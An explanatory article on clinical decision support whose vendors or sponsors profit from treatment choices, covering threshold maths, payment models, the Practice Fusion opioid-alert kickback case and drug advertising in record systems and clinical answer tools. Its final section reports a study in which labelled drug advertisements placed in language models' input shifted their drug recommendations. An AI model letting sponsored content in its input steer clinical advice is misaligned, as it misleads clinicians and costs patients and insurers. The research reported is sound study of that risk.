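# Clinical decision support when the developer has a commercial stake in treatment

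## How decision support affects care, and how its makers are paid

Clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives patient-specific information, scores, alerts or recommendations to people making decisions about care. Its users are mostly doctors and nurses, but insurers also use it when deciding what to pay for. Some CDS applies fixed rules, such as warning that two drugs interact. Some uses statistical models to estimate the chance of a disease, and some more recent CDS uses large language models to answer clinical questions in prose. Much of it runs inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software in which clinicians read and write patient records and place orders, so advice can appear as someone is about to prescribe a drug or order a scan.

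The vendor of a decision support tool is the company that develops or sells it, not the hospital, clinic or insurer that uses it. A vendor has a commercial stake in treatment when it, its owner or its sponsor gains or loses money depending on what care clinicians give, record or bill, or on what care an insurer refuses. Such a stake can harm patients even when the software works as designed, so it is a different problem from the more familiar one of errors in medical software.

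### From patient data to a treatment decision

ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant, illustrates the usual steps in building and using a predictive model. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses it as a running example. ADNEX's developers fitted the model to data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. For each patient, they had input data (what doctors could know before the operation) and an outcome label (whether the tumour proved malignant). They fitted the model by finding the formula that best links the input data to the outcome label. For a new patient, the formula returns a score, in this case the probability that the tumour is malignant.

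A probability affects care only if someone acts on it. Somebody has to choose an alert threshold, the score above which the software prompts action. For ADNEX, the usual recommendation is 10%, with advanced cancer surgery above that and a more conservative operation below. Somebody also writes the message and chooses which orders the screen offers, which one comes first and which box is ticked by default. The clinician then accepts the suggestion, changes it or dismisses it.

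Vendors and researchers most often quote such a model's AUC, the chance that it scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. On data from 894 later patients, 434 of them with a malignant tumour, ADNEX reached 0.91. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. As Van Calster and colleagues point out, dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would put even a woman at extremely high risk below the threshold but leave the AUC unchanged. Checking calibration would reveal that kind of fault. If a model is well calibrated, about 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the disease. ADNEX did less well on calibration, since the 894 patients had 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted.

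Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alerts that concern a patient who has the condition. At the 10% threshold, ADNEX put 578 women in the high-risk group, and 414 of them had cancer, a PPV of 72%. Another 20 women with cancer fell below the threshold. Unlike the AUC, the PPV depends on the threshold.

The harm a vendor's commercial stake can do depends on how often clinicians override bad advice. They may do so less often because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough checking. Two papers predicted this problem but did not measure it. Char, Shah and Magnus (2018), in *Implementing Machine Learning in Health Care*, expected it partly because hospital medicine is moving to shift work. Fewer clinicians then follow a patient from first symptoms to final outcome, so they have less experience of their own to check a tool's output against. Baird,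 Kibbe and Lesandrini (2020), in *Stakeholder bias in best practice advisories*, expected over-reliance to grow as clinicians come to trust alerts.

There is some evidence that a stated threshold influences doctors. Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues (2014), in *How do physicians decide to treat*, gave 41 participants, nearly all of them practising physicians, written cases of pulmonary embolism and leukaemia. Each case came with the benefits and harms of treatment and a statement that treatment is appropriate above a certain probability. Fewer participants chose to treat as the threshold rose. The survey was small and used hypothetical patients, and a model that included intuition and regret predicted the answers better than the threshold calculation alone, so the threshold was one influence among several.

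### Who pays the vendor, and for what

The simplest arrangement is a licence or subscription, under which the hospital pays a fixed fee however often its staff use the tool. The main alternative is a fee per use. Natarajan, Stewart and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for clinical AI*, give the example of Dragon Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for clinical documentation, which can cost $0.25 per "AI-assisted session". A clinic visit counts as one session, while a hospital stay may count as several. Some hospitals also grant vendors commercial rights to patient records, which may form part of the price. A low bill can leave out the value of those rights.

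Insurers sometimes cover the per-use fee. Medicare, the US federal insurance program for older people, agreed to pay hospitals up to $1,040 extra for a stroke case managed with Viz LVO, software that looks for blocked large arteries on brain scans. Parikh and Helmchen (2022), in *Paying for artificial intelligence in medicine*, argue that such payments encourage overuse whenever they exceed what the use is worth to patients and clinicians. Software is easier to overuse than a physical device because an extra run costs almost nothing and doesn't need a clinician's order. Their evidence comes from older imaging and devices, and they expected it would take years to learn whether AI follows the same pattern. They also warn that paying too little could keep useful tools out of hospitals.

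In other arrangements, the money comes from a company with a product to sell. Under sponsorship, the company pays for a particular function, as a drug maker did for the opioid alert in Practice Fusion's record system. Under advertising, it pays for space beside or inside the information that clinicians or patients read. *Advertising and large language models* asks how to label sponsored material or declare a conflict of interest when a chatbot effectively serves as a decision support tool.

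A vendor can also take a share of the revenue or savings from its product. Parikh and Helmchen describe device makers who sell at a discount and then collect part of the revenue the device brings in, and makers of antimicrobial catheters who agree to a lower price if the hospital shares what it saves on prevented infections. They suggest similar contracts for AI. Sharing savings is probably safer than sharing revenue when the savings come from preventing infections. But an insurer also saves money when it refuses care that a patient needed, and a vendor paid a share of savings earns the same percentage of that money.

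Even without such a contract, a tool's owner can have a stake in treatment through the rest of its business. An insurer can own the tool that helps decide what it pays for, and a company that runs clinics can own the tool that its doctors consult. *The Primary Care Medical Record Industry in Canada and Its Data Collection* draws on interviews to describe data brokers that operate clinics. The brokers use algorithms to list patients for whom new drugs might be suitable, and they pay the clinics' doctors for the time they spend reviewing the lists. One employee saw this as a service to doctors whom the drug company's sales representative had not yet reached.

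How the vendor's customers are paid affects all these routes. Under fee-for-service, an insurer pays a hospital or clinic a separate price for each visit, test and procedure, so income rises with the volume of care whether or not patients benefit. Even a flat licence is therefore not neutral, because a hospital that buys a tool out of its own budget needs it to cut costs or raise revenue. *Leveraging reimbursement strategies to guide value-based adoption and utilization of medical AI* warns that this may favour diagnosing conditions that bring in a lot of money for little medical value. The usual alternatives are bundled payment, which sets one price for a whole episode of care, and shared savings, which reward a group of providers for keeping a population's costs down. *Human-centered AI in healthcare teams* recommends using AI tools under both. They reward fewer complications, but they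 can also reward doing less than the patient needs.

### Training accidents and commercial stakes

In March 2018, Char and colleagues warned in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of two sources of harm. The first is bias that a model picks up from its data. Risk estimates from the Framingham Heart Study, for instance, were too high for some nonwhite populations and too low for others. Similarly, if doctors always withdraw care from extremely premature babies, a model trained on their records may treat extreme prematurity as always fatal. The second is the intent behind the design, which they compared to Volkswagen's use of software that cut a car's emissions only during tests. Decision support, they wrote, could raise the profits of its designers or buyers by recommending drugs, tests or devices in which they hold a stake, or by shifting referrals, "without clinical users being aware of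 it". They cited no actual medical case. Magnus told The Stanford Daily that intentional bias in the developer's interest was the greater worry, citing as an example an algorithm that allocates intensive care beds by patients' insurance status.

Baird and colleagues build on the 2020 Practice Fusion settlement to argue that a financial stake can distort an alert without anyone intending it. Their example is a message noting that a patient was in hospital for the same problem within the past 30 days. That one message may prompt a doctor to look up useful history or to record a different diagnosis, which would spare the hospital a financial penalty for readmissions. They propose asking whether each design decision benefits patients at least as much as it benefits anyone else.

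Intent is hard to prove, so a more practical way to tell a training accident from a harm that comes from the vendor's commercial stake is to ask how correcting it affects the vendor's income. Correcting an accident takes engineering time but leaves a better product to sell, whereas correcting a harm that comes from the stake reduces revenue for as long as the correction lasts. The vendor therefore has a commercial incentive to fix the first and leave the second in place. Some cases are surely mixed, since an accident that raises revenue may go uncorrected for longer than one that lowers it.

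A lean towards treatment does not prove that a stake exists, either. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) found that language models given clinical cases differed in their default leanings from one model family to another, and raised the possibility of unnecessary referrals where a model leans towards aggressive care. (The study took its aggressiveness scores from the models' own ratings, which nobody had checked against clinicians' judgment.)

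### A threshold with a payment in it

The threshold is where a stake is easiest to see in numbers. The standard account comes from Pauker and Kassirer, and Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate it. Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, compared with leaving that patient untreated. Let H be the harm of treating a patient who does not have it. If the probability of disease is p, treatment does more good than harm on average when

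pB > (1 − p)H, that is, when p > H/(B + H).

With B = 9 and H = 1, the threshold is 1/10, the 10% that doctors often use for ADNEX. Using this threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one.

Now suppose the developer also gives weight to a payment m for each treatment. The condition becomes pB − (1 − p)H + m > 0, and the threshold moves to

p > (H − m)/(B + H).

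The term m is in the same units as B and H, not dollars, and represents how far the developer lets money count against a patient's health. If m = 0.5, the threshold drops from 10% to 5%. If the developer gains when patients go untreated and m = −1, the threshold rises to 20%.

A hypothetical example with 1,000 people and a perfectly calibrated model shows how this affects patients. The model gives 600 people a 2% probability of disease, 200 people 7%, 100 people 15% and the remaining 100 people 50%. In total, 91 of them have the disease.

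| Payment weight m | Threshold | Patients treated | Sick patients among them | PPV | Net gain to patients (9 per sick patient treated, minus 1 per well patient treated) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 200 | 65 | 33% | 450 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 400 | 79 | 20% | 390 | 0.84 |
| −1 | 20% | 100 | 50 | 50% | 400 | 0.84 |

The AUC and calibration are the same in every row because the payment does not change the scores. A hospital that tested only the model's accuracy would find nothing wrong with any of the three versions. In the second row, the 200 people at 7% receive treatment that leaves each of them 0.3 units worse off on average. This is overtreatment, care whose expected harm and burden exceed its expected benefit. In the third row, the 100 people at 15% miss treatment that would have left each of them 0.5 units better off.

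The three versions differ in PPV, but the differences don't expose the problem. A developer could truthfully advertise that the version tuned to withhold care has the highest PPV of the three, or that the version tuned to sell care finds the most sick patients, 79 of 91.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that good discrimination (a high AUC) and good calibration cannot show that a model should be used. They recommend net benefit, which subtracts a weighted share of false alarms from the share of correct ones. With B = 9 and H = 1, it ranks the three rows in the same order as the net gain in the table. But the weight comes from the threshold, so a vendor who gets a hospital to accept 5% as the medically correct threshold has also set the weight, at one nineteenth per false alarm. With that weight, the second row has the highest net benefit. Net benefit therefore works as a check only if someone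 without the commercial stake sets the values.

A hospital also can't simply look up the right threshold. When researchers asked clinicians in different countries about ADNEX, the reasonable thresholds ranged from 5% to 40%, which includes both of the distorted thresholds in the table. The right threshold also depends on the patient. In the formula Djulbegovic and colleagues propose, a patient who minds the harms of treatment twice as much has a threshold twice as high. So a threshold of 5% is not suspicious by itself, and judging it requires knowing who chose it and what they stood to gain.

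### Other design choices open to a stake

Developers choose the outcome label before they set the threshold, and the label is harder to inspect. A model trained to predict who received a procedure can be very accurate and still reproduce any overuse in its training records. Commercial interests may also influence which problem a tool addresses. *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024* suggests this of NarxCare, a tool used in decisions about opioid prescribing. According to the paper, attention to the behaviour of individuals suited an industry that preferred not to discuss its own marketing. This is an interpretation of the tool's history and does not prove that anyone designed it for that purpose.

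Wording matters more now that language models write the advice. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the case of a short 14-year-old boy who might or might not receive growth hormone, and asked it to take the position of the doctor, the insurer and the parents in turn. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports that in such a case the model recommended treatment as the endocrinologist and gave a scientific-sounding argument for denial as the insurer. The facts about the boy were the same, so the difference came from a single line of instruction, which the reader of the answer might never see.

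The best measurement of whether people notice commercial steering comes from shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book through either a search engine or a chatbot, with a random fifth of the catalogue designated as sponsored. When the chatbot tried to persuade, 61.2% chose a sponsored book, against 22.4% with ordinary search placement, and most people did not detect the steering. A "Sponsored" label made no significant difference. The size of the effect may not carry over to doctors, who have training and legal duties that book buyers lack. The result for labels is still discouraging because labels are a popular remedy. University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*, for example, announces a proposal by Isaac Kohane and others for labels that would disclose the priorities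 built into clinical AI.

Decision support can steer a choice without persuasive language, by ordering or omitting options. Baird and colleagues ask whether, when several options would serve a patient about equally well, an alert will list only those that suit the business, such as referral to a preferred provider. Each listed option would be medically defensible, so a reviewer who checked them one by one would find no error. Older adults in focus groups for *Evaluation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System for Perioperative Care* raised much the same concern and wanted limits on private funding of such systems.

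Finally, a commercial stake affects which tools get built. *What Values are in AI?* (2025), a conversation with Kohane in NEJM AI, attributes where AI spreads fastest to reimbursement. It describes software that improves billing as advancing rapidly while dermatology and radiology were not yet broadly using AI to interpret images. An alert that reminds doctors to stop an unneeded drug may be cheap to build and good for patients, but no drug maker has a reason to sponsor it, and a fee-for-service clinic earns nothing extra when it works.

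## Practice Fusion: an opioid alert paid for by a drug maker

Practice Fusion was a San Francisco company that gave doctors' offices a free EHR. From July 2016 to spring 2019, the EHR ran a pain alert that an opioid maker had paid for and helped design to sell more of its drugs. The case is unusually well documented because Practice Fusion admitted the facts in return for deferred prosecution. The main source is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts* (2020), which contains those admissions and calls the drug maker "Pharma Co. X". Later that year the department charged Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. The charging document, the department's *Information* (2020), identifies Purdue as the company that paid. It also describes events inside Purdue, but these are allegations against Purdue, not admissions by Practice Fusion.

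### How Practice Fusion sold the alert

Practice Fusion's free software carried advertising and reached roughly 30,000 practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In secret deal with drugmaker, health-records tool pushed opioids to doctors*. The company also earned money by selling sponsorships of alerts, messages that suggested a test, an assessment or documentation for the patient whose record was open.

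When talks with Purdue began in autumn 2013, the idea was for the EHR to screen people for their suitability for long-term opioid treatment, including any history of substance abuse. This might well have helped patients, but the companies dropped it and built an alert to raise sales instead. The *Information* quotes a Purdue executive's 2014 reaction to news of an alert sponsored by a vaccine maker: "The key is understanding how it grows or protects scripts."

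By March 2015, doctors had become wary of high opioid doses, and the falling average dose of Purdue's leading product was a commercial problem for the company. The product was an extended-release opioid, a pill that releases the drug slowly over many hours. Practice Fusion proposed an alert based on the "brand objectives" of Purdue's three extended-release products. It would target patients who had never taken opioids and patients on immediate-release opioids, which were less dangerous but less profitable for Purdue. Purdue would also earn more if the alert kept patients on a consistent dose.

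A Practice Fusion employee then projected 2,777 added patients and between $8,458,232 and $11,277,643 in added opioid revenue, or about $3,000 to $4,100 per added patient. The employee put Purdue's return at 5.8 to 7.8 times the cost, and told colleagues to leave the return out of the written proposal and explain it to the client in person. Practice Fusion has admitted it understood at the time that selling decision support on the basis of such returns was unlawful.

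According to the *Information*, Purdue's marketers expected 22,500 patients to switch to extended-release opioids and a return of 2 to 1, which they later cut to 1.31 to 1. They predicted eight times as many patients as Practice Fusion's model did, and a much lower return. Because the two forecasts differ so much, neither is a good guide to what the alert did, though they are much better evidence of what both companies wanted it to do.

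The deal also included a research study. According to an internal Practice Fusion email from April 2015, the goal was "to sell it as a study" while getting commercial money to fund it. According to another email, sent after a presentation that September, Purdue's product managers had no interest in research and "this was all about marketing". The contract took effect on March 1, 2016. Purdue paid $959,700, of which $144,600 was for a retrospective analysis and $815,100 for the alert work. The money came in equal shares from the marketing budgets of its three opioid brands.

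Practice Fusion received a flat fee, so it earned nothing extra when a doctor wrote a prescription. Its commercial interest was in winning the sponsor and presumably in keeping it. A hospital or regulator that looked only for payments per prescription would have missed the arrangement.

The contract stated that the project would follow national evidence-based guidelines and would not encourage the use of any Purdue-specific product. But Purdue had told Practice Fusion that it held 83% of the market for branded extended-release opioids, so it would get most of the gain from promoting these drugs even if the alert never showed a brand name. According to a summary of the first design call, success meant more prescriptions for extended-release opioids in general and Purdue's in particular.

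### How the alert worked

The alert went live on July 6, 2016. It was really three alerts, and completing one could help to trigger the next.

1. The first encouraged the clinician to record a pain score from zero to ten.
2. The second suggested a Brief Pain Inventory, a questionnaire on how bad the pain is and how it affects the patient's life. It appeared if the patient had two or more scores of at least four within three months, or a diagnosis of chronic pain.
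3. The third called for a follow-up plan. It appeared if the patient had reported pain of four or higher twice within four months, or had chronic pain and a completed inventory.

The clinician filled in the plan by choosing from an alphabetical drop-down menu. The options included biofeedback, non-opioid painkillers, physical therapy, referral to a pain specialist and surgery. Another was "Opioid Therapy (short-acting, long-acting/extended release)".

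The words in that bracket came from marketers. In January 2016 Purdue's director of eMarketing asked for a checkbox where clinicians could record that they had started an extended-release opioid, expecting it to prompt them to reconsider the patient's treatment. Practice Fusion's account director sent back a draft that listed extended-release opioids as a treatment option. Neither director was a physician. Practice Fusion's chief medical officer approved the change, despite having no experience treating pain or prescribing these drugs.

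In April Purdue asked for a menu that combined opioids with the treatments in a *New England Journal of Medicine* article on opioid abuse. The article warned readers not to use it as clinical instruction for chronic pain. It also listed ways to reduce misuse, such as screening patients for addiction, testing urine and checking a state's prescription database. The companies used none of these, again leaving out screening for abuse risk, the subject of their first idea.

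The *Statement of Facts* compares the finished alert with three documents that should have constrained it.

| Document | What it called for | What the alert did |
|---|---|---|
| Opioid guideline of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), March 2016 | Prefer non-opioid treatment for chronic pain; start with immediate-release opioids; reserve extended-release ones for severe, continuous pain after at least a week of daily opioids | Listed extended-release opioids beside every other option, including for patients who had never taken an opioid |
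| Clinical Quality Measure 131, attached to the contract | A follow-up plan whenever a standard assessment finds pain | Asked for a plan only if pain was chronic or had passed a set level over time |
| Drug label approved by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Use for pain severe enough to need round-the-clock, long-term opioids when alternatives are inadequate | Did not check how severe the pain was, whether alternatives had failed or whether the prescriber had the necessary expertise |

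The departure from the quality measure is the odd one because it meant fewer prompts. The other two departures matter more because they removed an order of preference. The guideline ranks extended-release opioids near the bottom of its list of treatments, and an alphabetical menu doesn't show that ranking.

*Practice Fusion Settlement Highlights Government's Increasing Focus on Health Information Technology Certification* (2020), by Crowell & Moring, a law firm that advises health technology companies, objected that the government discounted the research the companies had cited and relied on studies that suited its case. The objection has some merit. The CDC guideline was voluntary, the menu offered plenty of alternatives to opioids, and doctors remained free to choose among them. But staff at both companies had read the guideline nearly four months before the launch, and the companies had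 promised in their contract to follow national guidelines.

According to the *Information*, one of Purdue's own physicians warned in April 2016 that the alert could increase the use of extended-release opioids, and that Purdue could not appear to be directing therapy. In June the physician had the planned analysis changed so that it would no longer track switches to extended-release opioids or extra prescriptions for Purdue's products. Nothing else in the project changed, and the alerts went live as the marketers had designed them.

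### Whether the alert changed prescribing

In December 2016 Practice Fusion presented its first results at Purdue's headquarters. By the end of November the alert had appeared during 21 million visits, involving 7.5 million patients and 97,000 healthcare providers. The presenters reported "a general shift toward EROs from IROs", or toward extended-release opioids from immediate-release ones. A Purdue lawyer at the meeting pointed out that the program lacked proper legal review and considered pausing it. The program continued, and the papers Practice Fusion then gathered for the legal review did not explain its commercial purpose. By spring 2019 the alert had appeared about 230 million times.

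Practice Fusion also reported how patients' pain scores had changed under each type of treatment. Extended-release opioids ranked last, with lower pain in 39.17% of patients, and second to last among patients with chronic pain. Doctors probably gave these drugs to the patients whose pain was hardest to treat, so the figures can't show that they work worse than the alternatives. But the figures also gave the sponsor and the vendor no medical reason to want more of these prescriptions, and neither company changed the alert.

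Practice Fusion admitted that clinicians who received the alerts prescribed extended-release opioids at a higher rate than those who did not. This comparison alone does not measure the alerts' effect. Two of the three alerts appeared only for patients with repeated or chronic pain, so clinicians who saw many such patients received more of them. A pain clinic would have received more alerts and prescribed more opioids than a dermatology practice even if everyone had ignored the alerts. The *Statement of Facts* gives neither the size of the difference nor any adjustment for differences between the clinicians' patients. The reported shift between types of opioid is also weak evidence, because the extended-release share rises even if doctors only prescribe fewer immediate-release opioids.

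The government also asserted that the alerts caused tens of thousands of additional prescriptions. Practice Fusion has not admitted this, and under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2020) it would have to do so only if it broke the agreement and failed to fix the breach. The *Information* makes the same assertion against Purdue, based on the difference in prescribing rates.

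The companies could have made a better comparison themselves, because they had a control group of clinicians who did not get the alerts. They used it for a poster at a public symposium. According to the *Information*, the poster reported that clinicians with the alerts completed roughly 4,800 to 6,300 more care plans a month than those without, and that the share of care plans mentioning opioid therapy had fallen from 33.1% to 20.2%. A smaller share of a larger number of plans may still mean more patients on opioids, and the poster did not examine what doctors prescribed. It concluded that decision support can help physicians follow guidelines for chronic pain, and did not disclose that marketing budgets had paid for the program.

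The best independent estimate of the alert's effect comes from two business school researchers, Li and Zhou (2025). Their paper, *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, uses Medicare prescription records from 2013 to 2021 for about 57,000 doctors. Of these, 5,401 had adopted Practice Fusion under a federal incentive program before the alert existed. The rest worked in the same areas and specialties but used other record systems. The table gives the average number of claims per doctor per year for long-acting opioids, the category that includes Purdue's extended-release products.

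| | 2013–2015 (before) | 2016–2018 (alert running) | 2019–2021 (after removal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice Fusion users | 16.2 | 13.7 | 9.5 |
| Comparison doctors | 17.5 | 13.9 | 8.7 |

Both groups prescribed fewer opioids over time, as expected during a national effort to reduce their use. The Practice Fusion users cut back more slowly, so they began below the comparison doctors and ended above them. After adjusting for differences between patients, doctors and areas, Li and Zhou estimate that the users made 5.9% more long-acting opioid claims in 2016–2018 than they otherwise would have, or about 0.8 extra claims per doctor per year. Their short-acting opioid claims showed no significant change, which is consistent with an alert designed to promote long-acting opioids.

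The estimated excess was larger in 2019–2021, mostly after the alert had ended, at 11.6%. The gap between the groups grew gradually while the alert ran, which lowers the 2016–2018 average, and it levelled off after 2019 without closing. Li and Zhou attribute this to habit, arguing that doctors who had followed the prompts for three years kept prescribing in the same way. Another possible explanation is that Practice Fusion was known for serving independent doctors, who may have been slower to cut back for unrelated reasons, but the gap would then probably have kept growing after 2019. The researchers also found that the excess persisted among doctors who moved to another city and so met new patients, and that it was smaller in states where more people had searched for Practice Fusion online after the case became public. The combined estimate for 2017–2021 stays statistically significant unless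 the two groups were drifting apart, for unrelated reasons, at more than about three quarters of the largest drift seen before the alert. These checks make the alternative less likely but don't rule it out, and the habit explanation seems less secure than the finding for the years when the alert was running.

The study's data also show which doctors had adopted the software but not which of them saw the alert, so its estimate is probably too low. An extra 0.8 claims a year for 5,401 doctors over three years comes to about 13,000 claims, from Medicare patients alone. Since the alert reached some 97,000 providers in its first five months, the government's "tens of thousands" is plausible if providers outside the study responded similarly.

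Either way, the effect on any one doctor was small. Even 50,000 extra prescriptions would be only one for every 4,600 alerts. A doctor who wrote one more long-acting opioid prescription a year would have had no reason to suspect the software. An Atlanta dermatologist who had used Practice Fusion for five years told the Los Angeles Times that she did not recall seeing such an alert.

### Why the payment was illegal

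The criminal case rested on the Anti-Kickback Statute. This US law makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully offer, pay, ask for or receive anything of value in return for recommending or arranging the purchase of something that a federal health program pays for. Practice Fusion took the $959,700 in return for an alert meant to produce opioid prescriptions, and the payment was a kickback because Medicare and other federal programs paid for some of those prescriptions. Prosecutors charged the company with two felonies, one for taking the kickback and one for conspiring with the drug maker to break the statute.

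That definition does not require a harmed patient or an inappropriate prescription. The departures from the guideline were therefore evidence of purpose, along with the sales model, the source of the money and the marketers' part in the design, but they were not the offence itself. Under the same wording, even a medically sound alert could be illegal if a drug maker paid for it to get its product recommended. The case also did not depend on whether the alert counted as a medical device, which is a separate question for the FDA.

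Practice Fusion's staff saw part of the problem early. An internal email from April 2014 warned that a sponsor's influence on clinical decisions "has legal implications", unlike a marketing program that displays a banner. A banner may also change what a doctor prescribes, but it looks like an advertisement, whereas the pain alert looked like medical advice. Vendors still sell advertising inside health records.

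The civil case relied on the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from anyone who submits a false claim for payment or causes someone else to submit one. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement*, the government argues that a claim for a prescription is false if a kickback has tainted it. On this theory, the vendor is liable because it caused the claim, even if the doctor who wrote the prescription knew nothing about the payment. A contract worth less than $1 million could therefore lead to a far larger liability.

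Practice Fusion agreed in January 2020 to pay $145 million. Of this, $25,398,300 was a criminal fine, $959,700 was the forfeited payment from Purdue, and $118,642,000 settled the civil claims. The states' Medicaid programs, which insure people on low incomes, shared $5,267,048 of the civil money. The State of Connecticut (2020) reported that its own program was due $336,088. The civil settlement covered both the alerts and allegations that Practice Fusion had obtained federal certification for its software by misrepresenting what the software could do.

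The company did not come forward voluntarily. According to the *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, it told the government several times that it had found nothing troubling, and it tried to limit the documents it handed over. Prosecutors carried out part of their investigation covertly. The company began to cooperate only after they told it in spring 2019 that they were ready to bring charges. It then promptly removed all the alerts that drug companies had paid for. Allscripts, which had bought the company in 2018 for $100 million, told the Los Angeles Times that the conduct predated the purchase. The contract did predate it, but the alert ran for more than a year under Allscripts' ownership.

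### The other sponsored alerts

The pain alert was one of fourteen that drug companies paid for under agreements made between November 2013 and August 2017. The *Settlement Agreement* alleges that the sponsors helped design the alerts by choosing the guidelines behind them, setting the criteria for when they appeared and, in some cases, drafting their wording. The government says that the alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards, and that Practice Fusion's legal department described the guidance behind one of them as "not the gold standard". Practice Fusion admitted nothing about the other thirteen, and no court has ruled on them. The public documents don't describe them in enough detail to judge whether they harmed anyone. Some may have been good for patients. An alert sponsored by a vaccine maker, for example, may raise the maker's sales by reminding doctors of a vaccination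 that a patient needs.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*, the settlement let Practice Fusion use sponsored alerts only after an independent oversight organization had reviewed and approved each one. The company also had to separate its clinical work from its commercial work more clearly and publish the documents behind the case on a website. A filing by Veradigm (2020), formerly Allscripts, adds that a compliance program had to cover both existing and new sponsored alerts for three years.

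Review before launch addresses the right problem, because the pain alert's faults were visible in its design. Anyone who compared the menu with the CDC guideline could have found them without prescribing data. But these duties bound only one company, and the three years were due to end in January 2023. Other vendors had only advice, such as Crowell & Moring's, which was to define what part marketing staff may play in clinical functions, to have clinicians and lawyers review such tools independently, and not to judge a tool by the sales of the treatment it suggests.

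### Later cases on the same theory

The department called this the first criminal action against an EHR vendor. Earlier civil cases against such vendors had mostly concerned false statements about what their software could do. The closest later case is the prosecution of Purdue, the company that paid, under the same statute. While its agreement lasted, Practice Fusion also had to report any evidence that other EHR vendors were taking kickbacks.

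A similar case involved another EHR vendor, ModMed. Li and Zhou excluded its users from their comparison group because, by their account, the company had taken kickbacks from Miraca Life Sciences for recommending Miraca's pathology laboratory services. The case concerned laboratory tests rather than opioids, but much the same legal theory applies, since federal programs also pay for laboratory tests and a vendor paid to recommend one laboratory has the same kind of stake in the doctor's order.

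## Clinical answer tools and record systems funded by drug advertising

OpenEvidence is a website and app that answers clinicians' medical questions, such as which blood thinner suits a patient with failing kidneys. The software searches journal articles and guidelines, and a language model writes a short answer with references. It is free for US clinicians who verify their professional status because drug and device makers buy advertisements. Practice Fusion kept its record system free in the same way.

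In July 2025 the company said that more than 40% of US doctors logged in daily and that it handled 8.5 million consultations a month. These figures are hard to reconcile, because 40% of the roughly one million practising US doctors would be 400,000 people, but 8.5 million consultations a month is only about 280,000 a day. "Daily" was probably a loose description of regular users, but even so, drug makers can reach a large share of US prescribers by advertising on the service. The company counted 18 million consultations in December 2025, and by then its yearly revenue had reportedly passed $100 million, mostly from advertising.

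OpenEvidence shows advertisements on the screen where clinicians ask their questions, including while they wait for an answer. It says that it labels the advertisements and that advertisers don't influence the answers. Any user can check the labels, but checking for influence would require access to the text that the software sends to the model, which users don't see.

OpenEvidence earns the same from a displayed advertisement whichever drug the answer recommends, so its direct stake is in how many questions clinicians ask and which diseases they ask about. But it also needs advertisers to come back, which they are more likely to do if their sales rise. Practice Fusion was paid a flat fee and had much the same interest in pleasing its sponsor.

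The best-known subscription alternative is UpToDate, a reference work that the publisher Wolters Kluwer sells to hospitals and individual clinicians. Specialists write and update its articles, and the publisher takes no drug or device advertising. An individual US doctor pays several hundred dollars a year. Because the money comes from readers and their employers, slanting an article towards a product would put income at risk instead of raising it. However, some of the specialists disclose payments from drug makers.

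### Advertising space inside health records

Drug makers can also buy space in the EHR itself. OptimizeRx, which had revenue of about $92 million in 2024, places their messages in other companies' record and prescribing systems and shares the income with those companies. ConnectiveRx sells a similar service, with an emphasis on patient discounts. Veradigm, which owns Practice Fusion, can sell space in its own record systems. A message may name a drug, offer a coupon towards the patient's share of the price or explain how to enrol a patient in the maker's support program. The seller can have it appear when the doctor opens a record with a particular diagnosis or is about to order a particular drug.

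Coupons are the hardest of these to judge. They help patients who could not otherwise afford a drug, but they lower the patient's price without lowering the insurer's, so an expensive brand-name drug can look as cheap as a generic to both the clinician and the patient.

One of these three companies maintains that its messages are decision support and not advertising. The claim is partly right, since a message matched to the open patient record does give patient-specific information. But the message can also be advertising, and a drug maker pays for it to promote a product. The claim may even work against the company, for the same reason that Practice Fusion's own staff worried more about sponsored advice than about banner ads.

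### Drug advertisements in a model's input

When a language model writes the advice, an advertisement might influence the model as well as the reader. The most relevant experiment appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in November 2026. Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York gave 33 physician-written cases to 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic and collected 258,559 responses (Shryock, 2026, *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads*). The models received each case either alone or directly after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement, with everything else unchanged.

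In the main test, the model had to choose one of four drugs for the patient. The advertisement described one of these drugs but did not ask the model to recommend it. The model chose the advertised drug in 35% of responses without the advertisement and 47.6% with it, a net change of about one in eight. In four combinations of model and case, the share rose from 0% to 100%. *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude : une publicité suffit à orienter leurs recommandations de médicaments* (Jeannot, 2026) reports that two of these combinations concerned dapagliflozin, a drug for heart failure.

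The results behind this average differed widely between developers. Jeannot, a Swiss physician, reports a rise of more than 20 percentage points for all three Gemini models, 3 to 18 points for OpenAI's models, and no clear effect for the three most advanced Claude models in the test. The test used the versions available in February 2026, and newer versions may behave differently.

The advertisements mostly changed which of several acceptable drugs the model recommended. They did not clearly increase recommendations of unsupported supplements or plainly inferior drugs. This pattern limits the direct medical harm, though the choice of drug can still cost a patient or an insurer a lot of money. It also makes the advertisements' influence hard to detect by checking answers against guidelines.

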